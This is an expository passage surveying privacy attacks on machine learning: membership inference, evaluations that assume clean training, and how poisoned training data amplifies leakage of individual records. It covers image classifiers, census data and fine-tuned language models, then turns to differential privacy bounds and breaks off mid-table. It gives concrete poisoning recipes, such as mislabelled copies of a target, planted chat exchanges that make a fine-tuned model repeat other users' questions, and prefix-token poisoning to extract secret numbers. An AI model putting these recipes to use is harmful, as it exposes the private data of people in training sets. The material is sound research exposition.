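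The attack takes a lot of compute because the adversary has to train new models for each new set of targets. A version that needs less compute trains shadow models in advance, without any of the targets, and checks whether the real model is more confident than they are. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false-positive rates for an adversary who can only query the model.

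Most attackers cannot train hundreds of copies of a large language model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open language model OLMo 2, compares what they might use instead. An attacker might have only the target model, or might also have a version its developers released from before the last stage of training. An attacker with enough computing power could repeat that stage using the published recipe. The study's strongest comparison uses an exact counterfactual of the target model, which no real attacker would have.

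Shadow models also bring the clean-training assumption into the attack. An evaluator uses them to estimate how a cleanly trained model treats a record. If somebody has poisoned the real model without the evaluator's knowledge, the evaluator will compare its score with the wrong score distributions. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really is a Member?* that poisoned data could make membership tests on language models do much worse than random guessing.

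### Three ways to choose the training data

Privacy games do not require clean data. Salem and colleagues describe three ways to choose the training set. The challenger can draw it at random, as in the game above, or somebody outside the game can supply a particular dataset. The adversary can also choose part of the training set, which represents a model trained on data from malicious contributors.

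The same three options exist for the target record, and the choice determines whose privacy the game measures. A random target gives the average risk, and a target supplied from outside gives the risk to one particular person. A target chosen by the adversary gives the worst case, because the adversary can pick an outlier that the model would probably get wrong unless it had trained on that record.

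Allowing poisoning takes only one extra step. In a version that Salem and colleagues take from *Truth Serum*, the adversary writes a set number of records before step 4. The adversary knows the training algorithm and the population but not the other training records. The challenger adds the adversary's records to the rest and trains as usual. For the hospital technician who can slip 50 images into the archive, that number would be 50.

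In this version, the challenger still runs the agreed algorithm in step 4, and the adversary can only query the finished model. The game therefore drops only one condition of clean training, that the data is honest.

### How papers state the exclusion

Researchers knew early on that privacy attackers might tamper with training. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) notes that attackers may act during learning, for example by "tampering with some of the training data". Papers that exclude such attackers do so in different ways, and readers can easily infer more from the wording than it states.

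Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, studied customers who misuse an online prediction service to infer private facts, such as a survey answer about infidelity. They "do not consider malicious service providers", or customers who break into the service, for instance by exploiting a software bug. Their reason is that people already knew these threats were important, whereas the attacks in the paper were less familiar. The passage does not mention poisoning. Its exclusions cover a malicious provider, who could tamper with training, but not someone who only contributes false records.

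In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) consider a curious or malicious user who can query a text model many times and see the probabilities it outputs. They contrast this user with the adversary in the work of Song and colleagues, whose training code hides records in the model. That adversary can influence training and therefore achieves "incredibly powerful attacks". Carlini, Liu and colleagues aim to show that models leak training data even when nobody has planted a backdoor.

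Jayaraman and Evans, who tested how much models trained with differential privacy reveal in practice, state the assumption most directly. They cite four examples of attacks that interfere with training, including the label-flipping attacks on support vector machines and the back-gradient attack on neural networks, but "assume a clean training process not under the control of the adversary". None of the four was designed to expose training records, so training-time attacks may have seemed at the time to be a separate subject from privacy. The paper also assumes that the software implements differential privacy correctly, which rules out accidental bugs as well as tampering.

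Some new papers still explicitly exclude attacks on training. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluate models trained on DNA sequences, but "explicitly exclude adversaries who can modify the training procedure (e.g., data poisoning)" and assume that training is already over. Leaks from these models could be especially harmful because people cannot change their DNA, and they share much of it with relatives.

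Other recent papers define the adversary's access so narrowly that tampering hardly comes up. *DIME* (2026), which presents a membership attack on image generators, says that the attack targets the deployment phase and needs no access to data collection or training. That does not rule out a stronger attacker who has such access. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), the adversary can submit the beginning of a DNA sequence and see how the model continues it, but has no direct access to the training data. This adversary might still have contributed a sequence to a public database before training began.

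Some system designers also set poisoning aside. *MedHE* (2025), a design for federated learning in healthcare, does not consider participants who deliberately send poisoned updates. *FedPoP* (2025), a protocol that lets participants prove they took part in federated learning, assumes that they do not poison their models. Neither paper is a privacy evaluation, but a developer who uses either design also relies on its assumption.

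### Canaries

Many evaluators who assume clean training add their own records to the training data. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, exclude data poisoning but plant artificial DNA sequences. These canaries serve a different purpose from poisoned data, so they don't contradict the assumption.

*The Secret Sharer* introduced a widely used version of the method. The evaluator chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in the digits at random and inserts the sentence into the training data. After training, the evaluator ranks all the numbers that could have filled the gap by how likely the model finds them. The canary's exposure is

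log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary)

Nine digits allow a billion possible canaries. If the model ranks the inserted one first, its exposure is about 30, the maximum. If it ranks the canary 1,000th, the exposure is about 20, and an attacker who tries the most likely numbers first needs only 1,000 guesses. A canary that the model has not memorized could rank anywhere, so its exposure is typically about 1.

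The random digits make the comparison fair. A model might assign a high probability to "Mary had a little lamb" because the phrase is common, even if it was not in the training data. But there is no reason for the model to assign one random number a higher probability than another unless that number was in the training data. Tests on real documents lack this safeguard. The OLMo 2 study warns that when members and non-members come from different dates or sources, a test may detect those differences instead of membership.

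Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Google inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times into a training set of about a billion word sequences. The model showed no sign of having memorized the rarest canaries. Even those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, meaning they were about 1,000 times as likely as other random phrases but still too unlikely for an attacker to extract.

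Canaries are compatible with clean training because no adversary chooses them. The evaluator knows which records they are, and can add them to the training data of a separate test model and keep them out of the model that goes to users. Canaries also measure how well a model memorizes the canaries themselves, whereas a poisoner who attacks privacy wants the model to reveal somebody else's record.

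Evaluators also try not to change the rest of the training. The procedure in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) removes one ordinary example for each canary copy it adds, so the dataset stays the same size.

The line is less clear in audits of differential privacy, which look for the records that leak most and compare the leakage with the promised limit. *Beyond Membership* (2025) describes the weakest auditor as an adversary who can only insert canaries before training and watch how the final model responds to them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), some stronger audits let the adversary define the whole dataset, which can make the model useless, and others change the training algorithm to accept a false gradient. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) focuses on auditors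 who alter only the raw inputs and see only the final weights, because recent work suggests that this is closest to practice.

These auditors can do some of what a poisoner can, but they work for the developer and use that ability to test a privacy guarantee. Which records they could choose determines whether their results apply to real poisoners. If an auditor adds random canaries to an otherwise ordinary dataset, the audit measures how well the model protects unusual records when the rest of the data is clean.

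### Measuring ordinary training on its own

One argument for assuming clean training is that developers need to know how much their own methods leak. *The Secret Sharer* compares two training settings that gave a language model nearly the same accuracy but differed greatly in how strongly the model memorized a canary that appeared nine times in the data. With one of the settings, an attacker could extract the canary. If someone had also poisoned the data, a developer could not have told whether the settings or the poison caused the difference.

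The setting that is safer on clean data may not be safer under attack, which weakens this argument. Yeom and colleagues used tampered code to make a seemingly private kind of network leak information. This gives some reason to worry, though poisoned data alone may do less harm.

But a developer who wants to know how much leakage poisoning adds still has to measure leakage without it. The versions of the game with and without poisoning differ by one step, so an evaluator can run both and compare the results. The clean test is worth running regardless, though it can't replace the test with poisoning.

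### Trainers who can leak anything

A dishonest trainer can copy private records into a model's weights or use secret keys to make the model reveal who was in the data. The trainer can also switch off any privacy protection in the training method. If a test allowed this, nearly every method would fail, and the results wouldn't help a developer choose between them.

This is a good reason to leave out dishonest trainers, but it does not apply to outsiders who only contribute records. The technician's 50 X-rays go through the hospitals' own training algorithm, which limits the damage they can do, just as the constant C limits the weight of a false record in a support vector machine. The amount of damage depends on the training method, so evaluators can tell good methods from bad ones by including the technician in their tests.

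A contributor who supplies most of the data may have nearly as much power as the trainer. This is a reason to limit the number of poisoned records in the test, but not to set it to zero.

Suppliers of starting weights are a harder case because they can alter every weight in advance, but the victim runs the fine-tuning. The victim's choice of fine-tuning method still affects privacy. In the language model tests by Wen and colleagues, altered weights exposed far fewer members when the victim used LoRA than when the victim fine-tuned the whole model. An evaluator could therefore learn something useful by including such a supplier.

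### Separate remedies

Security engineers often use a separate defence for each threat. A hospital can check where its images came from, review its training code and restrict who can change either, while its privacy team studies what the finished model reveals. *MedHE*, for example, excludes poisoned updates because they "require additional defenses".

But most of those defences address damage to the model's predictions. Accuracy tests catch a poisoner who makes the model worse, and certificates against label flipping guarantee that a prediction stays the same. A poisoner who wants the model to leak private information doesn't need to change its predictions on ordinary inputs. Such an attack could pass every integrity check, even though the privacy team assumes those checks have ruled it out.

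Some defences also interfere with each other. In MedHE, participants encrypt their updates so that a curious server cannot study them, but this presumably also makes it harder for an honest server to notice a poisoned update.

Dividing the work can still be reasonable if the privacy team names the checks it relies on and somebody has tested whether those checks catch poisoning designed to increase leakage. MedHE leaves the extra defences for future work, so a hospital that adopted the design as published would have to add its own.

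### The need for a poison budget

Leakage under poisoning depends on how many records the adversary adds, what they know and whether they can choose labels. Two evaluators may reach opposite conclusions about the same method if one allows ten poisoned records and the other allows 1,000. With clean training, the number of poisoned records is always zero, so results from different papers are easier to compare.

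However, clean evaluations also differ from one another in the number of shadow models, the false-positive rate and what the adversary knows about the population. Salem and colleagues found that small differences between versions of the membership game can substantially change the results. Researchers deal with this by stating their settings, and they could also state a poison budget, meaning the number of records the adversary can add. The game with poisoning already has this number as an input.

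Computing time is a stronger objection. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 shadow models one after another would take about 26 hours. The adversary's shadow models have to include the poison too, so each poison budget needs its own set, and testing four budgets would take over 100 hours. An ordinary likelihood-ratio attack can use the same shadow models for every target, but if each target needs its own poison, the training time rises further.

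Many companies also want to test a model they have already trained. Carlini and colleagues note that canaries and poisoning-based tests both require changes to the training process, which is why developers mostly use plain membership attacks. This explains why clean evaluations are common, but being easier to run doesn't make them evidence that poisoning is unlikely. An evaluator with a small budget could still test one realistic number of poisoned records on a few of the most sensitive targets.

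### Adversaries with no way in

A developer may also believe that nobody could have tampered with the training. If a company trained a model from random weights on its own machine records, with its own code, and never retrained it, clean training would be a reasonable assumption.

Even researchers who study attacks on training partly accept this argument. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) considers an adversary who directly interferes with training, but calls the access this requires "potentially unrealistic" outside federated learning, so it also considers an adversary who only contributes data. Even if no one can tamper with the training process, poisoned records may still arrive through an ordinary upload form.

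The argument also works only for a particular system, because whether a method is open to poisoning can depend on where it is used. A researcher who tests a new method on CIFAR-10 cannot know whether a hospital will later use it on images from 50 sites, or whether a company will use it on text from the public web.

A developer can answer this objection by listing everyone who could affect the data, code, weights, randomness and updates, and explaining what stops each of them from tampering. If the list includes people who can add records, the developer has to show that somebody checks those records well enough, or test what happens when nobody does.

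### "Out of scope" does not mean "safe"

Only the last of these arguments implies that poisoning is not a risk, and only for systems where it is true. The others are reasons an evaluator might choose not to test for it. The papers mostly distinguish between not testing for poisoning and claiming that it is not a risk. Fredrikson and colleagues call the threats they exclude important, and Jayaraman and Evans say only that attacks on training are out of scope.

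Readers can overlook the assumption of clean training when a result is reduced to a single number. Nemecek and colleagues score worst-case memorization risk by taking the worst result from three tests. They run those tests on models that nobody has poisoned, so an attacker who contributes DNA sequences to the training data could do more harm than the score suggests.

*The Secret Sharer* makes the stronger claim that, for Smart Compose, canary tests and limits on how much the model learns from any small group of users can together guarantee that the model is "never at risk of exposing any private word sequences" that one person wrote. The tests cover users who query the model, but not users who also write emails designed to make it memorize somebody else's words. The limits might stop a few such users, but only a test that included them could show whether they do.

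Jayaraman and Evans stress that measured leakage is a lower bound even when training is clean, because someone may invent a better attack. They found a large gap between the leakage that differential privacy allows and the leakage their attacks achieved. Weak attacks could explain some of that gap. Their adversaries also had no influence over the training data, so the experiments don't measure how much such influence would have narrowed the gap.

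## How poisoned data increases privacy leakage

An adversary who adds records to the training data can often learn far more about the other records than a test with clean training would suggest. In an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, a membership inference attack on unpoisoned models identified 7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. After the researchers added eight mislabelled copies of each target to the training data, the attack identified 59% at the same false-positive rate.

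### One more step in the privacy game

In the privacy game with poisoning, the adversary gives the challenger a fixed number of records before the challenger trains the model. Tramèr and colleagues use one form of this game for membership inference, attribute inference and extraction. Both players know the same list of possible secrets. The challenger picks one and adds it to the training data, and the adversary later guesses which one.

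The list determines which attack the game measures. For membership inference, its two entries are the target record and no record. For attribute inference, the list contains all versions of a record that differ only in the missing field. For extraction, it contains every possible value of the secret, such as all million six-digit codes.

The adversary needs poison that makes the target record's presence change the model as much as possible. Adding many correctly labelled copies of the record makes the attack harder. Suppose the hospital technician adds 20 copies of the politician's X-ray. The model will then memorize the X-ray and be very confident about it whether or not the hospitals had already included it, so the adversary can't use that confidence to tell whether they had. The hospitals' own copy also changes the model less when there are 20 others than it would have on its own.

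### A vote that the target decides

The adversary can do this perfectly against a simple model called a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and classifies a new input by a majority vote of the k most similar records. Suppose k is 3 and the politician's X-ray shows pneumonia. The adversary adds three records: a copy of the X-ray labelled "pneumonia", a copy labelled "healthy", and a slightly altered copy labelled "healthy". The adversary then has the model classify the original X-ray.

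| Was the X-ray in the training data? | The three nearest records | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The original (pneumonia), a copy (pneumonia), a copy (healthy) | Pneumonia |
| No | A copy (pneumonia), a copy (healthy), the altered copy (healthy) | Healthy |

A single query therefore reveals membership with certainty, as long as the altered copy is closer to the X-ray than any other honest record is. For a larger odd k, the adversary adds k − 1 exact copies, half with each label, and one altered copy.

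The poison also exposes records that would be completely safe from this kind of attack without it. If an X-ray lies in the middle of a large cluster of pneumonia images, then without the poison, removing it changes no vote on any input, so no query can show whether it was there.

### Forcing a record to become a support vector

Removing a record that is not a support vector also leaves a support vector machine unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues proved that one poisoned point can force many such records to become support vectors.

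Suppose the training data are a positive at (0, 1) and a negative at (0, −1), and the target is a positive at (3, 2). The boundary is the horizontal axis whether or not the target is included. The adversary now adds a poisoned point labeled negative at (3.1, 1.8), right beside the target. If the target is in the data, the boundary has to pass between the two points, and the margin is about 0.11. If the target isn't in the data, the margin is about 0.74. The adversary can use queries to measure how far the poisoned point is from the boundary, and so learn whether the target was in the training data.

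The proof covers target records that "protrude", meaning that some straight boundary between the classes is closer to the target than to any other record of its class. A record deep inside its class cannot protrude, but data with many features have few such records. The proof also assumes that a straight boundary can separate the classes and that the adversary knows every other training record, which few real attackers would.

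An attacker with a copy of the model may not need queries. An SVM with a kernel has to store its support vectors to classify anything, and these are training records, so anyone who has the model also has those records. Tramèr and colleagues trained SVMs on 2,000 images of two types of clothing and added 200 images with flipped labels. This increased the average number of original images among the support vectors from 121 to 512 with a linear kernel, and from 176 to 642 with a polynomial one. The false labels make the classes overlap, so more of the original images affect the boundary. With a linear kernel, a developer can avoid this exposure by publishing only the weight vector w, which combines the support vectors into a single sum, and the bias b.

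### Mislabelled copies and image classifiers

Neural networks are harder to attack with this precision because their training is partly random. To calculate the best poison, an attacker would have to compare the range of models that training might produce with the target and without it. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method, based on the idea that outliers leak the most. The attacker can't change the target, but can make it an outlier by adding copies of it with a wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, and the genuine record, if it is in the training data, strongly influences the model in the opposite direction.

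They chose 250 CIFAR-10 images at random and added between 1 and 16 copies of each, giving all copies of an image the same wrong label. They trained 128 models, each on all the mislabeled copies and a random half of the 50,000 training images. They then ran the likelihood-ratio attack on each model, using the other 127 as shadow models, and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, poisoned | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, poisoned |
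|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 7% | 59% | 22% | 69% |
| False-positive rate when the attack identifies half the members | 24% | 0.05% | 2.5% | 0.025% |

The 59% figure is for eight copies of each target, about 0.03% of the training set per target. A single copy increased detection by a factor of 1.75.

Suppose the technician initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the politician's X-ray is in the data. If the CIFAR-10 rates applied to X-rays, a positive result from an attack on a clean model would raise this to 41%, and one from an attack on a poisoned model would raise it to 86%. If the X-ray was in the data, the attack would also be about eight times as likely to give a positive result on the poisoned model as on the clean one.

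One of the targets was a photograph of a ship. Clean models were between 99.99% and 100% confident in the correct label if they had trained on the photograph, and between 99.98% and 100% confident if they had not, so the two ranges overlapped almost completely. With 16 mislabelled copies added, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had trained on the photograph, and never above 2.4% for the others. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that the photograph itself was in the training data. A model this unsure of the correct label will probably also misclassify the target, so a doctor who later used such a model on the politician's X-ray could get a wrong diagnosis.

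The models' test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, but their training data contained poison for 250 targets at once, up to 4,000 images in total. Poison for a single target would probably reduce accuracy too little for anyone to notice. Untargeted images were no easier to identify than before, and repeating the experiment with only 50 targets gave similar results.

### Records that were safe before

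Poisoning mostly affects people whom an ordinary attack would be unlikely to identify. Tramèr and colleagues selected the 5% of CIFAR-10 images that were hardest to identify in clean models and the easiest 5%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, four mislabelled copies increased detection of the hardest images from 0.1% to 43%. Without poisoning, the attack already identified 73% of the easiest images, and poisoning made little difference to them.

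A developer who relies on a privacy evaluation with clean training data might protect only the outliers. That would leave a patient with a typical X-ray unprotected, and an attacker can turn that X-ray into an outlier by poisoning the data.

Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 mislabelled copies, the model's confidence in different images becomes so similar that one threshold works for all the targets, so the attacker has little need to train shadow models. An attack with a single threshold and no shadow models identified 0.1% of members in clean models, no better than guessing, and 43% in poisoned ones.

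Almost any wrong label works, but every copy must have the same one. When the researchers gave the copies different wrong labels, the attack did worse than with no poison, because the model spread its confidence over many classes and the genuine record hardly changed that confidence. Altering both the image and the label also weakened the attack.

The attacker does not need the exact image. In one test, the attacker had only a similar picture, often of the same object from another angle, and used it for both the poison and the queries, and detection fell by less than a factor of 1.6. The technician might succeed with a different X-ray of the same patient, although nobody tested this on medical images.

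These attacks rely on the model's confidence, which some services hide. *Chameleon* (2023) presents an attack for services that return only a label. The attack adapts the poison to increase leakage and needs relatively few shadow models. Label-only attacks without poisoning had not yet worked well at low false-positive rates.

### Missing fields and secret codes

For attribute inference, the attacker doesn't know which version of the record is real, so the poison has to include all of them. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Adult, a demographic dataset of 48,842 people, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The attacker knew everything in a person's record except their gender. The poison contained equal numbers of male and female versions of the record, all with the wrong income label. The model then had a high loss on both versions, and the real record lowered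 the loss on the version with the correct gender.

With 16 poisoned records per target and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 30% of the women, compared with 1% for an earlier attack on clean models. When each attack identified half the women, the earlier one mislabelled 39% of the men and the new one 1.2%.

The researchers also trained a model to guess gender from the other fields, without access to the attacked model. This model did better than the earlier attack on clean models, which suggests clean models revealed little beyond ordinary correlations in the population. The poisoning attack did better than this model once it used at least four poisoned records. The result was weaker for marital status. Poisoning raised detection from 4% to 18%, but at false-positive rates above 5%, guessing from the other fields still worked better than any of the attacks.

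To test extraction, Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They added a 125-token passage that ended in a random six-digit code. The attacker knew all of the passage except the code, and ranked every possible code by the probability the model assigned to it.

A language model has no labels to falsify, but an attacker can add training examples that repeat the text before a secret and end differently, such as with a row of zeros. The model becomes confident in the zeros, so the real secret has more influence on it. The attacker may also be able to choose the text before the secret, for example by designing the form in which users enter it. Secrets that followed computer code or random tokens leaked more than those that followed ordinary sentences.

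| What the attacker could do | Average exposure of the code, in bits |
|---|---|
| Query the model | 3.1 |
| Query it and train shadow models | 7.4 |
| Query it and poison the data | 7.3 |
| Train shadow models and add 64 false endings | 9.2 |
| Also choose the text before the code | 11.4 |

In the last case, poisoning reduced the number of guesses the attacker needed to find half the codes from 9,018 to 230. It also raised the share found within 100 guesses from 10% to 42%. Poisoning alone was about as useful as shadow models alone. This matters because the attacker has to train shadow models, and few attackers can afford to train a large language model.

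The figure of 230 guesses applies to an attacker who controls the text before the secret, and the researchers call this a strong assumption. An attacker who can only add false endings gains less and needs to know at least eight tokens (about six English words) of the text just before the secret.

### One dishonest partner out of two

An attacker with much more data can expose everyone's records without choosing targets. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two parties, such as two hospitals, that train a model together through secure multiparty computation. Each supplies 12,500 CIFAR-10 images. One party is dishonest and gives all its images the same label, which turns the honest party's images from all other classes into outliers.

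At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of the honest party's images that the attack identified from 9% to 16%. The false-positive rate needed to identify half of them fell from 24% to 3%. For the images that had been safest, detection rose from 0.1% to 3.7%. This attack uses far more poison than the targeted one and achieves less for any particular record, but the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the individuals.

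### Poison with correct labels

An attacker can't use mislabelled copies if a radiologist assigns the labels after the images arrive. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes poisoned data designed for this situation, which exposes membership for a whole class instead of one record.

Suppose the attacker wants to find out which photographs of aeroplanes were in the training data, and the developer trains only the last few layers of a pretrained network. As in *Poison Frogs!*, the attacker alters photographs of cats so slightly that reviewers still label them "cat", but the earlier layers represent them like aeroplanes. The layers being trained therefore receive what are, in effect, mislabelled aeroplanes. They have to memorize details of individual aeroplanes to tell them from the altered cats, and this memorization reveals which aeroplanes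 were in the data.

The table averages results over all ten CIFAR-10 classes for one of the five networks tested, with 1,000 poisoned images added to 10,000 unpoisoned ones. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Poison | AUC | Members identified at a 1% false-positive rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
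| None | 0.642 | 1.21% | 76.8% |
| Mislabelled | 0.893 | 3.08% | 73.5% |
| Correctly labelled | 0.868 | 2.46% | 73.8% |

Using correct labels barely lowers the attacker's AUC. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identifies only 2.46% of members, compared with 1% for random guessing. AUC, like advantage, is an average and can hide this weakness. Chen and colleagues mostly used a simpler membership attack than the likelihood-ratio attack, which may explain part of the weakness.

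The correctly labelled attack also depends on the developer leaving the pretrained network unchanged. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, this attack raised AUC only from 0.573 to 0.581, because fine-tuning gradually undid the effect of the tiny changes. The mislabelled attack became stronger with fine-tuning, reaching an AUC of 0.923, but it needs images similar to the developer's. With photographs from a different collection, it increased AUC by at most 0.066 and sometimes lowered it.

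### Learning about the whole dataset

A poisoner may be more interested in a group than in any individual. Suppose several companies pool their emails to train a spam filter, and one of them wants to know how many of the others' emails are negative in tone, which could signal business trouble. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021), which appeared a year before the work on individual records, showed how a contributor can learn this by poisoning the training data.

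The dishonest company contributes negative emails and labels them all as spam. Honest negative emails dilute this poison, so its effect depends on how many of them there are. Let p be the share of the training data that is poison, and t the share of honest emails that are negative. Consider a negative email whose wording gives it a probability q of being spam according to the honest data. After poisoning, the probability becomes

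(p + t(1 − p)q) / (p + t(1 − p))

Suppose p is 0.1 and q is 0.37, so a clean filter would let the email through. If 30% of honest emails are negative, the probability rises to 0.54 and the filter labels the email spam. If 70% are negative, it rises only to 0.46 and the email still gets through. The attacker can distinguish the two cases from the filter's answer alone. In practice, a filter makes mistakes, so the attacker submits 500 to 1,000 borderline inputs and trains shadow models to learn which answers help distinguish the two cases.

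Chase and colleagues tested the attack on US census records and the Enron emails. With 9–10% of the training data poisoned, it distinguished two possible proportions, such as 5% and 10% negative emails or 40% and 60% women, more than 90% of the time. Guessing would succeed half the time. The attack worked even for a random feature unrelated to the model's task. An earlier attack, which used the model's weights but no poison, did little better than chance on that feature.

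More poison does not always help the attacker, because a model trained mostly on poison contains little information about the honest data. In one test on the Enron emails, the attack started working less well at around 30% poison.

Reducing overfitting doesn't protect against this attack. The proof assumes a model that generalizes well, and in the tests the attack improved as the honest dataset grew. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that such proportions stay hidden either, since it limits the influence of single records.

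*SNAP* (2022) extends this line of work to inferring whether the training data contain any record with a certain property. For example, an attacker might ask whether the hospitals treated anyone from a particular village. The attacker needs only a description of the property, whereas membership inference would require a particular patient's full record.

### Larger language models

Companies often fine-tune chatbots on questions and answers that users contribute. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether one contributor could use this process to recover other people's questions. Their attacker knows only the general subject of those questions, such as mathematics, and doesn't know which model the company uses.

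The attacker contributes ordinary questions with answers. For each question, the attacker adds a second exchange in which a user asks for a question about a topic, such as matrices, and the assistant replies with that same question. From these examples, the model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including those contributed by other people. After the company releases the model, the attacker asks it for questions on about 400 topics.

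The table shows the share of other contributors' questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,140.

| Model | Mathematics, clean | Mathematics, poisoned | Mathematics and coding, clean | Mathematics and coding, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 6.48% | 1.19% | 1.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.77% | 1.90% | 6.07% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 4.47% | 1.21% | 5.53% |
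| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.44% | 1.84% | 2.59% |

Poisoning increased leakage in all eight cases, but by very different amounts. The same model could leak much more on one dataset than on the other, so a company that tested only one could easily underestimate the risk. Halving the number of poisoned examples to 50 made little difference in several cases, and the largest model leaked slightly more, at 8.84%.

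The attack is weaker when the attacker can write only the user's side of the conversation and the company's own chatbot supplies the replies. Under this restriction, the attacker recovered 3.49% of questions from the largest model in the mathematics test. Training only on the answers also reduced leakage, although poisoning still increased it in most cases. But an attacker who sent more queries recovered 19.31% of the mathematics questions from Qwen2.5-7B.

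*Loss Landscape Poisoning* reports much higher rates for a narrower target. The attacker wants a secret that follows a known phrase, such as the nine-digit US Social Security number after "SSN number for Alice is", and contributes training data that contains the same phrase with wrong numbers.

In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, varying the false endings made extraction harder because training made each wrong number more likely. The newer attack avoids this by putting a short string of tokens before each poisoned sentence. The attacker uses a similar model to choose the tokens so that when the victim's model learns the wrong number after the string, that number becomes less likely when the phrase appears without the string. The real number then stands out from similar ones.

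With clean training, none of the 100 planted secrets had a probability above 10% in any of the three Llama models, which had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. With poisoned data, at least 98 of the 100 had a probability above 50% in each Llama model, so an attacker would usually need only one or two attempts. In GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, 57 of the 100 had a probability above 50% with poisoned data.

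The conditions favoured the attacker. The models went through the data 20 times, which encourages memorization, and the attacker had another model with the same design. The attack worked best with about 100 poisoned records per secret. Fifty had little effect, and 500 or more weakened it. Targeting 100 secrets with 100 poisoned records each would require 10,000 poisoned records, while the Llama models had only about 51,000 ordinary training examples.

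Mangaokar and colleagues misled membership tests on language models by poisoning the training data. They also found a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to poisoning. The problem remains even if the test counts close paraphrases of a text as members. A publisher using a membership test to check whether a company trained on its articles could therefore get a false answer if someone else had poisoned the data.

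### What the attacker has to know

The attacks that achieve the most for a given amount of poison usually require the attacker to know a lot about the target.

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, nearest neighbours with k = 3 | The exact record and its label | 3 records |
| Membership, SVM | The exact record and all the other training records | 1 record |
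| Membership, image classifier | The image or a similar one, and its label | 8 copies |
| Missing field | Every other field and the label | 16 records |
| Six-digit code | Some of the text just before the code | 64 passages |
| Nine-digit number | The phrase before the number, and the design of the model | About 100 records per secret |
| Other people's questions | The general subject | 50–100 examples |
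| Membership in a class, correct labels | The pretrained network, and similar images | 1,000 images added to 10,000 |
| Proportion with a property | The training algorithm, and sample records with and without the property | About 10% of the data |
| Membership of all honest records | The kind of data the other party holds | Half the data |

The work on larger language models confirms the main finding from 2022, that a small amount of poison can expose other people's records. Tramèr and colleagues needed a median of 230 guesses to recover a six-digit secret code. The newer attack usually needs one or two to recover a nine-digit one, though it uses more poison and many more passes over the data.

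Other results suggest that the effect of poisoning has limits. Tramèr and colleagues reported that poisoning made their attacks 10 to 100 times more effective, but Furukawa and Oprea found increases of 1.1 to 4.6 times with 100 poisoned examples when the attacker knew only the subject of the data. Correctly labelled poisoned examples made little difference at low false-positive rates. Neither 2026 study tested membership inference, so it is unclear whether the rise from 7% to 59% would also occur in large language models.

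## What differential privacy guarantees when data is poisoned

A poisoner can expose a record only if that record makes a detectable difference to the trained model. Differential privacy limits the difference any one record can make. The training algorithm enforces this limit for every possible dataset, so it still applies when an attacker has written part of the data, or even all of it except the target record.

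### A limit for every dataset

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one of its records. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. When ε is small, the algorithm is almost as likely to produce any given model without the record as with it. The term δ allows for rare failures. Developers typically set it below one divided by the number of records, as Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023) explain in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*. A larger δ can make the guarantee worthless. For example, a program that picks one record at random from a million and publishes it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ =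 0.000001, yet it exposes somebody every time.

Suppose the hospital technician tests whether the politician's X-ray was in the training data. Let S be the set of models that would lead the technician to answer "yes". If the X-ray was in the data, the probability of getting such a model is the test's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore gives

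true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This holds for any test, however many queries the technician sends and however many shadow models they train.

Suppose the technician has also added 50 mislabelled copies of the X-ray. The training data contain those 50 copies whether or not the hospitals included the original, so the two possible datasets still differ by one record and the limit stays the same. The limit would be the same even if the technician had written every other record.

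With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test can identify at most 0.27% of members, plus δ. If the technician initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the X-ray is in the data, a positive result raises this to at most 2.7% when δ is negligible. The table shows how quickly the limit rises as ε grows, with δ = 0.

| ε | Most members a test can identify at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Most correct guesses if half the targets are members |
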